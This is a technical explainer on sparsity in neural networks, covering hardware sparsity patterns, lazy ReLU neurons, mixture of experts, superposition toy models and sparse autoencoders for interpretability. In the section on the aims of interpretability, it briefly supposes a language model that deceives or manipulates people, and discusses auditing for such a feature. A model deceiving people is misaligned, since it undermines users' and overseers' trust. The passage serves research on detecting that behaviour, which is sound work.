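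The measured gains are usually smaller. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) reports speed-ups of about 1.4 to 1.5 times. The gains also depend on how much input the chip processes at once. In tests on an A100 with a small Llama model, *SlideSparse* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.16 times with 64 rows of input and 2.00 times with 8,192. A milder pattern, with six non-zeros in every eight values, ran at 1.40 times the speed of dense multiplication with the larger input but 0.81 times with the smaller one.

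Engineers can also save time by storing each number with fewer bits. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) compared this method with 2:4 sparsity. Applying 2:4 to 16-bit values or reducing them to 8 bits should in theory double the speed, but 2:4 had five to sixteen times the error and was slower on all three GPUs tested. It also saves less than half the storage, because it has to record the positions of the values it keeps. With 8-bit values, it takes an average of 5 bits per original entry (4 for the values and 1 for the positions), the same as a dense matrix of 5-bit numbers.

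The 2:4 pattern becomes useful once a model runs at the lowest precision the chip supports. At that precision, Qin found that it made the main matrix multiplications 1.3 to 1.7 times faster, but the model needed a lot of retraining to recover its accuracy. Few people seem to think the speedup is worth the retraining. Qin reports that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, dropped support for 2:4 in 2026 because so few people used it.

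Those results are mostly about weights, but activations can be easier to fit into the pattern when most are already zero. Madhyastha and colleagues trained billion-parameter models and found that forcing the hidden activations into the 2:4 pattern left the training loss almost unchanged, at 2.755 compared with 2.758 for the dense model. Doing the same to both weight matrices raised it to 2.844. They also combined sparse weights with a stricter pattern for activations, which they estimate would make training 1.35 to 1.39 times faster overall. The estimate comes from timings of individual multiplications, not complete training runs.

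Other researchers have recently tried to exploit scattered zeros directly. Earlier formats packed the non-zeros of a whole row together, but a GPU computes a large matrix in separate tiles, so packing needed a second pass over the results. Cetin and colleagues, from Sakana AI and NVIDIA, pack each tile as soon as the GPU has computed it. They trained a model of 2 billion parameters in which more than 99 per cent of the hidden units were zero. With their kernels, it processed text 20.5 per cent faster and trained 21.9 per cent faster than a dense equivalent. This is a real gain on current chips with many texts running at once, but it is small given how many of the units were zero.

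### The lazy neurons

Cetin and colleagues used an L1 penalty to get so many zeros, but ReLU transformers become sparse without one. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), Li, You and colleagues counted the non-zero hidden units in the feed-forward blocks of trained transformers. On average, 3.0 per cent were non-zero in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3 per cent in ViT-B/16, an image model. Each block has 3,072 hidden units, so T5 used about 92 per block for a given token (a word or part of a word). Before training, about half were non-zero.

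The active units varied from input to input. In one layer of T5, about 93.5 per cent of the units were active less than a tenth of the time, but none was permanently off. Larger models had a smaller percentage of their units active, although wider ones had more active units in total.

Li and colleagues first suspected that the sparsity came from structure in the data. To test this, they trained image models on random labels, on images made of random pixels, and on an endless supply of random images with random labels. With random labels or random images, every layer still had fewer than 10 per cent of its units active. With the endless random data, some middle layers reached 10 to 20 per cent, still far below the half that were active at the start of training.

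They suggest that gradient descent itself favours sparsity early in training. Suppose the last layer's output is Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ is a unit's activation and vⱼ is its vector of output weights, and the correct answer is t. For the error ½‖Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ − t‖², the slope with respect to one active unit aᵢ is

aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(vᵢ · vⱼ) − vᵢ · t

At the start of training, the output weights are random and average zero, so the second and third terms are zero on average. The first term is always positive, so training tends to reduce the unit's activation. This lowers the error because an active unit with random output weights mostly adds noise. The proof covers only the beginning of training, because the weights soon come to depend on the answers.

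Li and colleagues also enforced sparsity by keeping only the 128 largest activations in each block of an image model. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 74.85 to 74.83 per cent. But when they replaced 80 per cent of the training labels with random ones, the sparse model scored 30.8 per cent, compared with 25.4 for the ordinary one. The sparse model was also more accurate on noisy test images. As in the experiments of 2011, sparsity helped when the data were poor. It cut the time per token by only about 10 per cent in the largest language model they tested.

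### GELU, SwiGLU and the loss of exact zeros

Many later models replaced ReLU with smoother functions. SiLU is

SiLU(x) = x · 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and GELU has a similar shape. For an input of −2, ReLU gives 0, SiLU about −0.24 and GELU about −0.05. SwiGLU, now common in language models, is the three-matrix block described above with SiLU applied to the gate. Its hidden units are products of two numbers that are almost never exactly zero, so there is nothing to skip without changing the output.

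Designers switched from ReLU to smoother functions such as GELU and SiLU because these seemed to train slightly faster and give slightly better results. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) doubt that the difference matters much. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens and found that all three functions performed about equally well.

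Models with smooth activation functions still have many activations close to zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* measured what share of activations could be dropped, without retraining, before a model lost 1 per cent of its performance. The share was generally higher in larger models, but Lomeli and colleagues, citing that work, put it at 40 per cent at most for a model with 8 billion parameters. Getting close to 90 per cent requires further training or a different activation function from the start.

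Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the smooth function in existing models with ReLU and continued training. Lomeli and colleagues made a smaller change. They kept SiLU for positive inputs, set negative ones to zero, and added an L1 penalty whose strength adjusts automatically until the model reaches a chosen level of sparsity. Here are the main results, along with those of Cetin and colleagues:

| Model | Zeros in the hidden units or gate | Loss of quality | Gain |
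| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 7B (Mirzadeh and colleagues) | 1% → 94% | 1.6 points of accuracy | 38% fewer operations |
| Llama 7B (Mirzadeh and colleagues) | 0% → 62% | 1.3 points | 27% fewer operations |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Lomeli and colleagues) | none → 90% | 1.6 points | 2.5 times fewer operations in feed-forward blocks |
| 2B model trained from scratch (Cetin and colleagues) | over 99% | 0.3 points, within chance | 20.5% faster |

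The accuracy figures come from different sets of tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, restoring zeros to a finished model seems to lower accuracy by one or two points, while training with them from the start may barely lower it. Mirzadeh and colleagues think the short retraining, not ReLU, caused some of the drop they measured.

Lomeli and colleagues also redesigned the gate, because the original limits the speedup to a factor of 3. Their version uses far fewer parameters for the gate and adds the saved parameters to the other two matrices. At 90 per cent zeros, it made the feed-forward blocks 3.31 times faster on a GPU. A model has to use this gate from the start of training to keep its full size, so existing models can't get the whole benefit.

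Some current models do have activations that are exactly zero. NVIDIA's Nemotron family uses squared ReLU, max(0, x)², and Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *BitSparse* that 92.7 per cent of the hidden activations in Nemotron-H-8B were zero. They use these zeros to save memory during training. Their format stores the non-zero values, plus one bit per entry to mark whether it is zero, for an average of about 2.2 bits per entry instead of 16. This reduced the memory needed per token by 30 per cent, but the multiplication that follows is still dense.

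### Mixture of experts

Many of the largest models use a coarser kind of sparsity, usually called mixture of experts. It replaces a single feed-forward block with several, called experts. For each token, a small network called a router scores every expert. The model runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. With eight experts and two active per token, the model stores the weights of all eight but does only a quarter of the arithmetic needed to run them all.

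This suits GPUs because the skipped weights come in large blocks. If 1,000 tokens each use two of eight experts, an expert receives 250 tokens on average. The GPU can gather these into one matrix and do an ordinary dense multiplication by the expert's weights, without tracking the positions of individual zeros. But every expert has to stay in memory, and an expert that receives too many tokens can delay the others.

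Mixture-of-experts models use only a small part of the network for each input, so Graham has some reason to see them as a return to the sparseness of brains. But developers adopted the design for large models mainly to add parameters without a matching increase in computation, and the vectors that enter and leave the experts are still dense.

The two kinds of sparsity can also be combined. Lomeli and colleagues started from a model that used two of its eight experts for each token, and trained it until 88.6 per cent of the gate values inside the experts were zero. This raised its prediction loss from 1.981 to 2.064. Running one expert per token instead of two raised the loss slightly more, to 2.073, and produced no zeros inside the expert.

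### Why sparse units can still be hard to read

None of these methods was designed to make a model's units understandable, and sparsity alone doesn't guarantee that they will be. Li and colleagues found that most units in a network were inactive for any one image even when the images were random pixels with random labels. Such data contains no objects or categories for a unit to represent.

Units trained on real data are more likely to mean something, but one unit can still have several unrelated meanings. A unit that responds to both chess notation and French recipes could be off for 98 per cent of text. Its zeros would save as much computation as those of an equally sparse unit that responded only to chess, but someone who saw it switch on wouldn't know whether chess or a recipe had caused it. This can happen when a network represents more features than it has units, which researchers call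 superposition.

The number of active units can still suggest how much processing a token needs. Cetin and colleagues found that few units were active for tokens such as "doesn", where the next token is easy to predict, and many for words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde". But the count doesn't show what any of the active units represents. Knowing which expert handled a token doesn't show this either, because each expert contains many hidden units.

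## Why did interest in sparse codes return?

Until about 2012, researchers judged sparse codes mostly by whether they improved recognition accuracy, but since about 2022 they have judged them by whether people can read and edit them. The newer work usually leaves a dense model unchanged and computes a sparse code from its activations. The code has to describe what the model represents, but it doesn't have to make the model more accurate.

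### What researchers want to do with them

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) links the "resurgence" of sparse dictionary learning to the hope of assuring, debugging and controlling neural networks.

Assurance, or auditing, is the most ambitious of these aims. Tests can show that a model behaves well on the inputs people try, but not that it will never deceive or manipulate anyone. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggest that a complete list of a model's features would help, because one could then check whether the parts needed for some harmful behaviour exist. The list might also reveal problems nobody had thought to test for. They concede that showing a model has no "deceptive behavior" feature isn't quite the same as showing that it won't deceive.

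Someone debugging an image model might want to know why it reacted to a photograph as it did. Elhage and colleagues give the example of splitting the activations for a dog's head into parts that represent a floppy ear, golden fur and a snout. This is hard if each unit responds to several unrelated things.

The case for using sparse codes for control, or steering, depends on whether the extracted features are the ones a model uses for its predictions. Hindupur and colleagues reason that if they are, changing them should change the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

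Some researchers mainly want to understand how networks work. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, compares this research to a neuroscientist's study of the brain. Networks may also have learned something worth knowing about the subject they were trained on. For example, Hindupur and colleagues report that in models trained on proteins, some units of the sparse codes correlate with binding sites.

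### Readable word vectors

Researchers were already making sparse codes for people to read before 2022. The dense word vectors that became standard after 2013 worked well, but their individual numbers had no apparent meaning, so several groups tried to convert such vectors into sparse ones in which each number had a meaning people could recognize.

*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) tested its word vectors with a version of a game called word intrusion. A judge sees five words. Four have the highest values on one unit of the code, while the fifth, the intruder, has a low value on that unit but a high value on another. In the set "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". If the unit has a clear meaning, the intruder should be easy to spot. A judge guessing at random would be right 20 per cent of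 the time.

Murphy and colleagues had already used word intrusion in 2012 to compare dense vectors with sparse, non-negative ones. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dense vectors scored 46 per cent and the sparse ones 92 per cent. The sparse vectors were therefore easier to read, and they predicted human behaviour and brain scans about as well as the dense ones.

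Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding with an L1 penalty to dense word vectors that had already been trained. GloVe vectors of 300 numbers became codes of 3,000 numbers, 91 per cent of them zero. Across four kinds of word vector, judges found the intruder 57 per cent of the time with the dense vectors and 71 per cent with the sparse ones. Agreement between judges also rose, from 70 to 77 per cent. The test used only the 25 units that varied most in each code, so it provides little evidence about the rest.

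The sparse codes were also more useful, raising the average score on seven language tasks from 71.0 to 75.2. But they were 10 to 20 times longer than the original vectors, which gave the classifiers more features to use. When Faruqui and colleagues set some values to zero without making the vectors longer, the average fell to 69.8 with one method and 69.0 with another, so the zeros alone don't explain the improvement.

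*SPINE* (Subramanian et al., 2017) used a k-sparse autoencoder, a kind that Makhzani and Frey had proposed for images, to convert GloVe and word2vec vectors into sparse codes. Klindt and colleagues report that these codes were more interpretable than earlier ones on a word intrusion test. Today's sparse autoencoders do much the same with language model activations.

Arora and colleagues showed in 2018 that sparse coding could also separate the meanings of a word. Their method described the dense vector for "tie" as a sum of several atoms. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026), the most important atoms were close to words about clothing and words about competition records. A dense vector could thus contain several readable parts even if none of its individual numbers was readable.

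### Why the axes of a dense code can be arbitrary

Dense codes are hard to interpret partly because training may not favour any particular set of axes. Rotating a code and its dictionary together leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Similarly, if we rotate the vector that one layer of a network passes to the next and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, the network gives the same output for every input. A training objective that depends only on the output therefore can't favour either version. Elhage and colleagues say such a representation has no privileged basis, and give word vectors and the vectors passed between transformer layers as examples. We have no more reason to expect a single number in such a vector to be meaningful than an arbitrary direction.

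A sparsity penalty can distinguish between the versions. Rotating the code (1, 0) by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example, raises both its L1 norm and its L0, which goes from 1 to 2. This works only if the data are sparse along some set of axes. If the vectors form a round Gaussian cloud, every rotation gives the same average L1 norm, so the penalty can't distinguish between them.

ReLU also makes the axes matter, because it acts on each unit separately. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1), not (1, 0). So rotating the inputs to a ReLU layer changes what the network computes. This may be why some units in image models respond to a single recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout.

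However, many units in ReLU layers are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. Elhage and colleagues found that units with one clear meaning seemed rare in large language models. Units could be polysemantic simply because the features don't line up with individual units. For example, if two features in a two-unit layer point along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both units respond to both features. A rotation is enough to give each feature its own unit in this case, but no rotation can do so if there are more features than units.

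### More features than dimensions

Superposition is possible because the directions that store features don't have to be exactly perpendicular. A space with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with m. A network could use these, but the features would then interfere somewhat, so that one active feature looks like weak activity in others.

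Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would lead small networks to do this. They made artificial data in which each input x was a list of n features. Each feature was zero with probability S, and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, and b is a list of constants. Training minimised the squared error in each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

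With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how often the features were zero. When they were never zero, it stored the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When they were zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

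A smaller case shows why sparsity matters. Suppose a network has to represent two equally important features in one dimension. It can store the first and always output the average value for the second, or it can store h = x₁ − x₂ and read out the two features as max(0, h) and max(0, −h). The second method is exact when only one feature is active, because ReLU sets the negative reading for the other to zero. When both are active, they partly cancel, which happens less often when the features are sparser.

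If both features are always active, sharing gives an average squared error of 0.33, compared with 0.08 for dropping the second feature. If each is independently active 10 per cent of the time, sharing gives 0.003 and dropping gives 0.031. Sharing then causes errors only on the 1 per cent of inputs where both features are active. A network without the ReLU never gains from superposition, because nothing removes the false readings.

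Networks can also compute with features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden units to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method needs two ReLU units per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. When the features were always active, each unit was used for a single feature. When each feature was active only once in a thousand inputs, every unit was highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, the network had units of both kinds.

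The rarer the features were, the more of them each unit had to represent. This helps explain why units in ReLU transformers can be hard to interpret even though they are mostly inactive.

How the networks mixed features also depended on how often those features occurred together. The networks tended to store two features that never occurred together in opposite directions, and kept features that often occurred together perpendicular if there were enough dimensions. A unit that responds to both chess notation and French recipes would cause few errors, because few texts contain both.

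*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same toy model with equally important features and distinguishes partial from full representation. A network with 30 dimensions and 400 features might store 100 in superposition and drop the other 300, or store all 400. Even a method that decoded the network's activations perfectly would recover only the features the network stored.

Researchers from Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results of *Toy Models of Superposition*. It is harder to establish whether real networks behave the same way, because nobody has a list of their true features. Elhage and colleagues point out that in InceptionV1, an image model, later layers have a larger share of polysemantic units. The toy model predicts this pattern, because later layers also represent more specific things, such as floppy ears, which are rarer than edges. This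 evidence is suggestive, but Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the polygons and other neat arrangements may be peculiar to the toy model.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose three features have directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two feature directions is −0.5. To read out a feature, we take the dot product of its direction with the stored vector and apply ReLU. The table shows the results when each active feature has a value of 1.

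| Active features | Stored vector | Dot products | After ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the readout is exact. When two are active, it identifies the right features but halves their values. When three are active, their directions cancel, and the stored vector is the same as if none were active.

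Ivanitskiy and colleagues use these directions to store amounts of red, green and blue. Dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3) are stored as the same vector, because adding equal amounts of all three colours doesn't change the vector. If we know that at most two of the three colours are present, the vector must represent dark red.

Sparse coding uses the same knowledge. For the stored vector (0.5, 0.87), every non-negative code that reconstructs it exactly has the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t), where t is zero or more. The L1 norm is 2 + 3t, so it is smallest at t = 0, which gives the code (1, 1, 0). This code has the correct values as well as the correct features. When all three features are active, the same method gives (0, 0, 0), which is wrong.

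### Can sparse coding undo superposition?

Elhage and colleagues considered two main ways of dealing with superposition, and mixtures of the two. One is to train models that don't use it. This was easy in their toy models, where an L1 penalty on the hidden activations was enough, but they expected that removing superposition from real models would greatly reduce performance. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) likewise describes building networks with one concept per unit as difficult, and perhaps impractical without orders of magnitude more computing power.

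The other way is to train an ordinary model and then look for its feature directions. This is sparse coding again, with the model's activations in place of images. It doesn't harm the model, but Elhage and colleagues warned that it would be a huge engineering problem for a large language model. It might mean analysing millions of units over billions of tokens, with a dictionary a thousand or more times larger than the number of units. Sparse autoencoders made the search more practical because they compute each code in one pass.

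Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, explains why recovery might work. If a vector has N entries, of which at most K are non-zero, it is usually possible to recover it from M measurements when M is larger than about

K log(N/K)

times a constant, provided the measurements are suitably spread out. With a million possible features and 100 active at once, K log(N/K) is about 920. Large language models represent each token with thousands of numbers, so the requirement isn't obviously out of reach, though the constant matters.

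However, if each feature is active for a fixed share of inputs, adding features also raises K. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the number of features a network can store then grows only in proportion to its number of dimensions, although it can store more features per dimension when the features are rarer.

A ReLU readout, like the one in the triangle, is weaker than full sparse coding. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved how many on-or-off features can be active before this readout fails. With d dimensions and suitably spread directions, it identifies every combination of up to roughly √d active features, and nearly all random combinations of up to roughly d/log n, where n is the total number of features. For a model with 4,096 dimensions and a million features, ignoring constants, the first limit is about 64 active features and the second about 300.

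These calculations assume we know the feature directions, but for a real model we have to learn them too. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved that under certain conditions there is only one efficient dictionary. Suppose a dictionary describes every activation vector exactly with at most K features. Then no other dictionary can do so with fewer active features, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many.

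They illustrate the idea with someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree" for it. To describe a tree on its own, that person would need another word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the "sidewalk" part. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would be more efficient.

The proof requires every set of K features to occur together in sufficiently varied amounts, but many combinations may never occur in text. Peng and colleagues also proved, under weaker conditions on co-occurrence, that smaller dictionaries should find the most common features first. In a test on two text-embedding models, about 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 atoms also appeared in all five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 atoms. The dictionaries therefore aren't arbitrary, but a feature can be stable without the model using it.

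### Why would features be directions at all?

Compressed sensing works only if the features add up linearly. Klindt and colleagues support this assumption with identifiability theory, which studies when a learning method must recover the hidden variables that produced its data. They rely on a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues, which shows that a network trained to classify represents a linear transformation of the hidden variables if the data come from a certain kind of process and training reaches the best possible solution. Sparse coding could then recover the individual features, except for their order and scale.

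But the two parts of this argument rest on conflicting assumptions. The theorem assumes that the representation has as many dimensions as there are hidden variables, whereas in superposition it has fewer. The theorem also assumes dense hidden variables on a sphere, while compressed sensing needs sparse ones. Klindt and colleagues list both gaps as open questions.

They also tested additivity more directly by adding an image model's representation of an elephant to its representation of a pink ball. The sum resembled the model's representation of a picture containing both. They saw the same pattern in ten more examples, but not when they added the raw pixels instead. This is good evidence that some features add up approximately, but it doesn't show that all of them do.

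### The assumptions in dispute

The assumption that each feature is a single direction is probably the most contested. Some models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions, and some features seem to depend on a vector's length as well as its direction, as Hindupur and colleagues note. Sparse coding might still describe a circle with several atoms, but someone reading those atoms one at a time could miss the circle.

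Simple addition also loses information about which properties belong together. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a blue triangle and a red square. Adding the directions for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same vector for this scene as for a blue square and a red triangle, so a model that can tell the two scenes apart must represent more than this sum.

The case for sparsity is stronger, because most words don't refer to any given person and most parts of an image don't contain a dog's head. But the L1 penalty may not select these sparse features. Suppose a model has one direction for text in base64, a way of writing data as characters, and a perpendicular one for digits within such text. If both directions are used to represent those digits, each with a value of 1, the L1 norm is 2. If a single direction halfway between them is used instead, the L1 norm is only 1.41.

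The penalty therefore favours replacing the broad feature with narrower ones. Dorrell shows that this splitting follows from the sparse coding objective and need not reflect how the network is organised. Peng and colleagues expect the broad feature to return in a large enough dictionary, and they found cases of this in their tests. They limit the number of active features instead of penalising the L1 norm, which may explain some of the disagreement.

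The assumption that feature directions overlap little is hard to check without knowing the true features, and the toy models give some reason to doubt it. When correlated features couldn't have perpendicular directions, the networks placed them side by side. If real models do this too, overlap will be greatest between features that are often active together, which are the hardest to separate.

Sparse coding methods also rest on different assumptions. According to Hindupur and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder with a ReLU encoder works best when a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others, while one with a fixed number of active units suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. Two such autoencoders can reconstruct a model's activations about equally well and still find different concepts.

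## How do sparse autoencoders extract features from dense models?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary and a fast encoder together, much as Predictive Sparse Decomposition did for image patches in 2008. It is trained on the activations of a finished model, whose weights do not change. Each atom in the dictionary is a candidate feature, and someone then has to work out what it represents.

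### From activations to a sparse code

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, by O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, includes a typical example. They trained an SAE on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in these steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the vector x at one layer for each token. Here the text had 406 million tokens and each vector had 768 numbers.
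2. Encode the vector as h = ReLU(Vx + d), where V is a matrix with one row per unit and d is a list of constants. The code h had 16,896 units, 22 times as many as the vector had numbers.
3. Decode the result as x̂ = Wh + b, where W is the dictionary and b is another list of constants.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust V, d, W and b so that the loss falls.

In the form that *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives, the loss is

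‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σₖ hₖ‖wₖ‖

averaged over many tokens. This is the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty that multiplies each unit's value by the length of its atom wₖ, so training can't lower the penalty just by making atoms longer. O'Neill and colleagues fixed every atom's length at 1 instead.

The encoder resembles the soft threshold that Coates and Ng used on photographs, but its weights can differ from the atoms, and each unit has its own constant. After training, the average token activated about 36 of the 16,896 units, or 0.2 per cent. The normalised reconstruction error was 0.061, where 0 would be perfect.

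The choice of layer affects what an SAE can find. *Scaling Monosemanticity* used the vectors passed between layers halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. These vectors are shorter than the hidden activations of a feed-forward block, so training on them takes less compute. The researchers also expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that these vectors hold information accumulated from earlier layers. An SAE trained on the output of a single block shows only what that block contributes.

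During training, some units stop responding to any input, as in Makhzani and Frey's very sparse codes. O'Neill and colleagues gave such units new random directions every 15,000 steps, but 11 per cent were still unresponsive when training ended.

### Naming a unit and checking the name

Training does not reveal what each unit represents. To find out, researchers usually collect the pieces of text that activate the unit most strongly and look for what they have in common. They can also multiply the unit's atom by the model's output matrix, which shows which next words the atom makes more or less likely.

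There are thousands of units to interpret, so a language model has to do most of the work. O'Neill and colleagues picked 500 units at random. For each one, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the ten tokens that activated the unit most and the words the unit promoted and suppressed, and GPT-4o wrote a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o then read the description and predicted which new examples would activate the unit. The examples included at least five that did activate it and five that did not.

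The predictions were scored with F1, which combines the share of picks that were right with the share of activating examples that were picked. If five of the ten examples activate the unit, and the second copy picks five and gets three right, F1 is 0.6. The median for the SAE's units was also about 0.6, which is not impressive, because picking all ten examples would give 0.67.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* sets two requirements for naming a unit after a concept. The concept should reliably be present when the unit is active, and changing the unit's activation should change the model's behaviour in a related way. For the first requirement, Claude 3 Opus rated how well activating text matched the unit's description, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a clean match). These ratings don't measure how often the concept appears when the unit is inactive.

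For the second requirement, researchers edit the code and pass the change back to the model. Replacing x with a decoded vector would also throw away whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and that alone could change the model's behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a cleaner edit:

x′ = x + W(h′ − h)

where h′ is the edited code. To switch off a unit with value 3, for example, one subtracts three times its atom from x and leaves everything else alone.

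Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a unit's description as a hypothesis, and they say that examples chosen only because they activate the unit are weak support for it. Near misses are better evidence. A unit named "Golden Gate Bridge" should stay off for the Brooklyn Bridge, but random text would rarely include such a case.

### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty makes active units too small. Suppose a single atom of length 1 is present with a true value of 1, and λ = 0.2. Training then tries to minimise

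½(1 − z)² + 0.2z

The slope of the loss is z − 1 + 0.2, which is zero at z = 0.8. The loss there is 0.18, compared with 0.20 at the correct value of 1, so training moves z toward 0.8 instead of 1, an error called shrinkage.

Every active value shrinks by the same 0.2, so weak features lose the largest share of their value. A true value of 5 becomes 4.8, a loss of 4 per cent, while a true value of 0.3 becomes 0.1, a loss of two-thirds.

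Newer SAEs separate the decision to turn a unit on from the value it takes. JumpReLU gives each unit a threshold θ, which it learns during training:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

A JumpReLU sparse autoencoder (SAE) sets a feature's activation to zero if it falls below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Training usually penalizes the number of active features, called L0, regardless of how large their activations are. Because this number changes in jumps, gradient descent has to use an approximate slope to adjust the thresholds. Gated SAEs reach a similar result by computing whether a feature is active separately from how large its activation is.

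TopK keeps only the k largest values, a method Makhzani and Frey proposed in 2013 for their k-sparse autoencoder. Their encoder used the atoms as its weights, whereas current versions usually learn separate weights. TopK doesn't need an L1 penalty, so it avoids shrinkage, and researchers can set the number of active units directly.

Here is what the three methods do to the same responses, assuming perpendicular atoms of length 1:

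| Response | L1, λ = 0.2 | JumpReLU, θ = 0.2 | TopK, k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column also shows the drawback of TopK, which keeps the same number of units for every token, however simple or complicated its context. BatchTopK sets a total for the whole batch and keeps the largest responses across all its tokens. If a second token had responses of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, a total of four would give three units to the first token and one to the second. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this comparison.

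The best choice of k depends on the data. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test with 128 known features in which TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of them with k = 20 but only 23.4 per cent with k = 50. In a real model, nobody knows how many features are active. The choice of k also affects what the atoms look like. When Makhzani and Frey had earlier lowered k from 100 to 40 on handwritten digits, the atoms changed from small local marks to longer strokes.

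No variant is best on every measure. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but that it had mixed results against JumpReLU when researchers measured how much the reconstructions harmed the predictions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They also warn that fixing shrinkage doesn't ensure that an SAE finds the intended features.

Sparse autoencoder variants can learn different kinds of atoms from the same data. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) trained several variants on handwritten digits. The most frequently active atoms of the ReLU version looked like whole digits, while those of the JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK versions looked like pen strokes. Both are reasonable ways to describe a digit, so how someone interprets the data would depend on which variant they used.

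A large dictionary tends to split a broad feature into narrow ones, as in the base64 example, and a narrow unit can also absorb part of a broad one. For instance, a unit for words beginning with S might stay off for "snake" because the snake unit's atom already includes that information. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address both problems by requiring small groups of units to reconstruct the activations on their own, before larger groups add detail. The small groups therefore have to keep the broad features. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, with 500 million tokens of training text, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports much less splitting and absorption than in ordinary SAEs.

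### The amortisation gap

Every variant so far computes its code in one pass. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the work of training the encoder is spread over all later inputs. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best codes that could be found by optimising separately for each input.

The earlier example of three features in a plane shows why there is a gap. Suppose at most two features are active at once, each with a value of 1. The first unit should then output 1 for the vectors (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), because each contains the first feature, either alone or with one of the others.

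Before the ReLU, a unit's response is a weighted sum plus a constant, so it changes at a steady rate along any straight line. The response must be 1 at (0.5, 0), because this point is halfway between the second and third vectors. It is also 1 at (1, 0), so it must be 1 all along the horizontal axis, including at (−0.5, 0). But (−0.5, 0) is halfway between the vectors for the second feature alone and the third feature alone, so the response there must be zero or less. No choice of weights can meet both conditions.

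Sparse coding gets all of these cases right. O'Neill and colleagues prove more generally that if there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active together, an encoder with one layer of weights can't always find the correct code, even when sparse coding could.

The theorem shows that the gap exists, but not that it is large. Makhzani and Frey had proved a condition under which one pass is enough to pick the right units. The number of active features times the largest overlap between two atoms must be no more than half the ratio of the smallest active value to the largest. With 64 equally active features, the largest overlap can be at most 1/128. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about twice that. The condition therefore can't be relied on to hold for large language models, but an encoder may still do well on most inputs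 because the condition covers the worst case.

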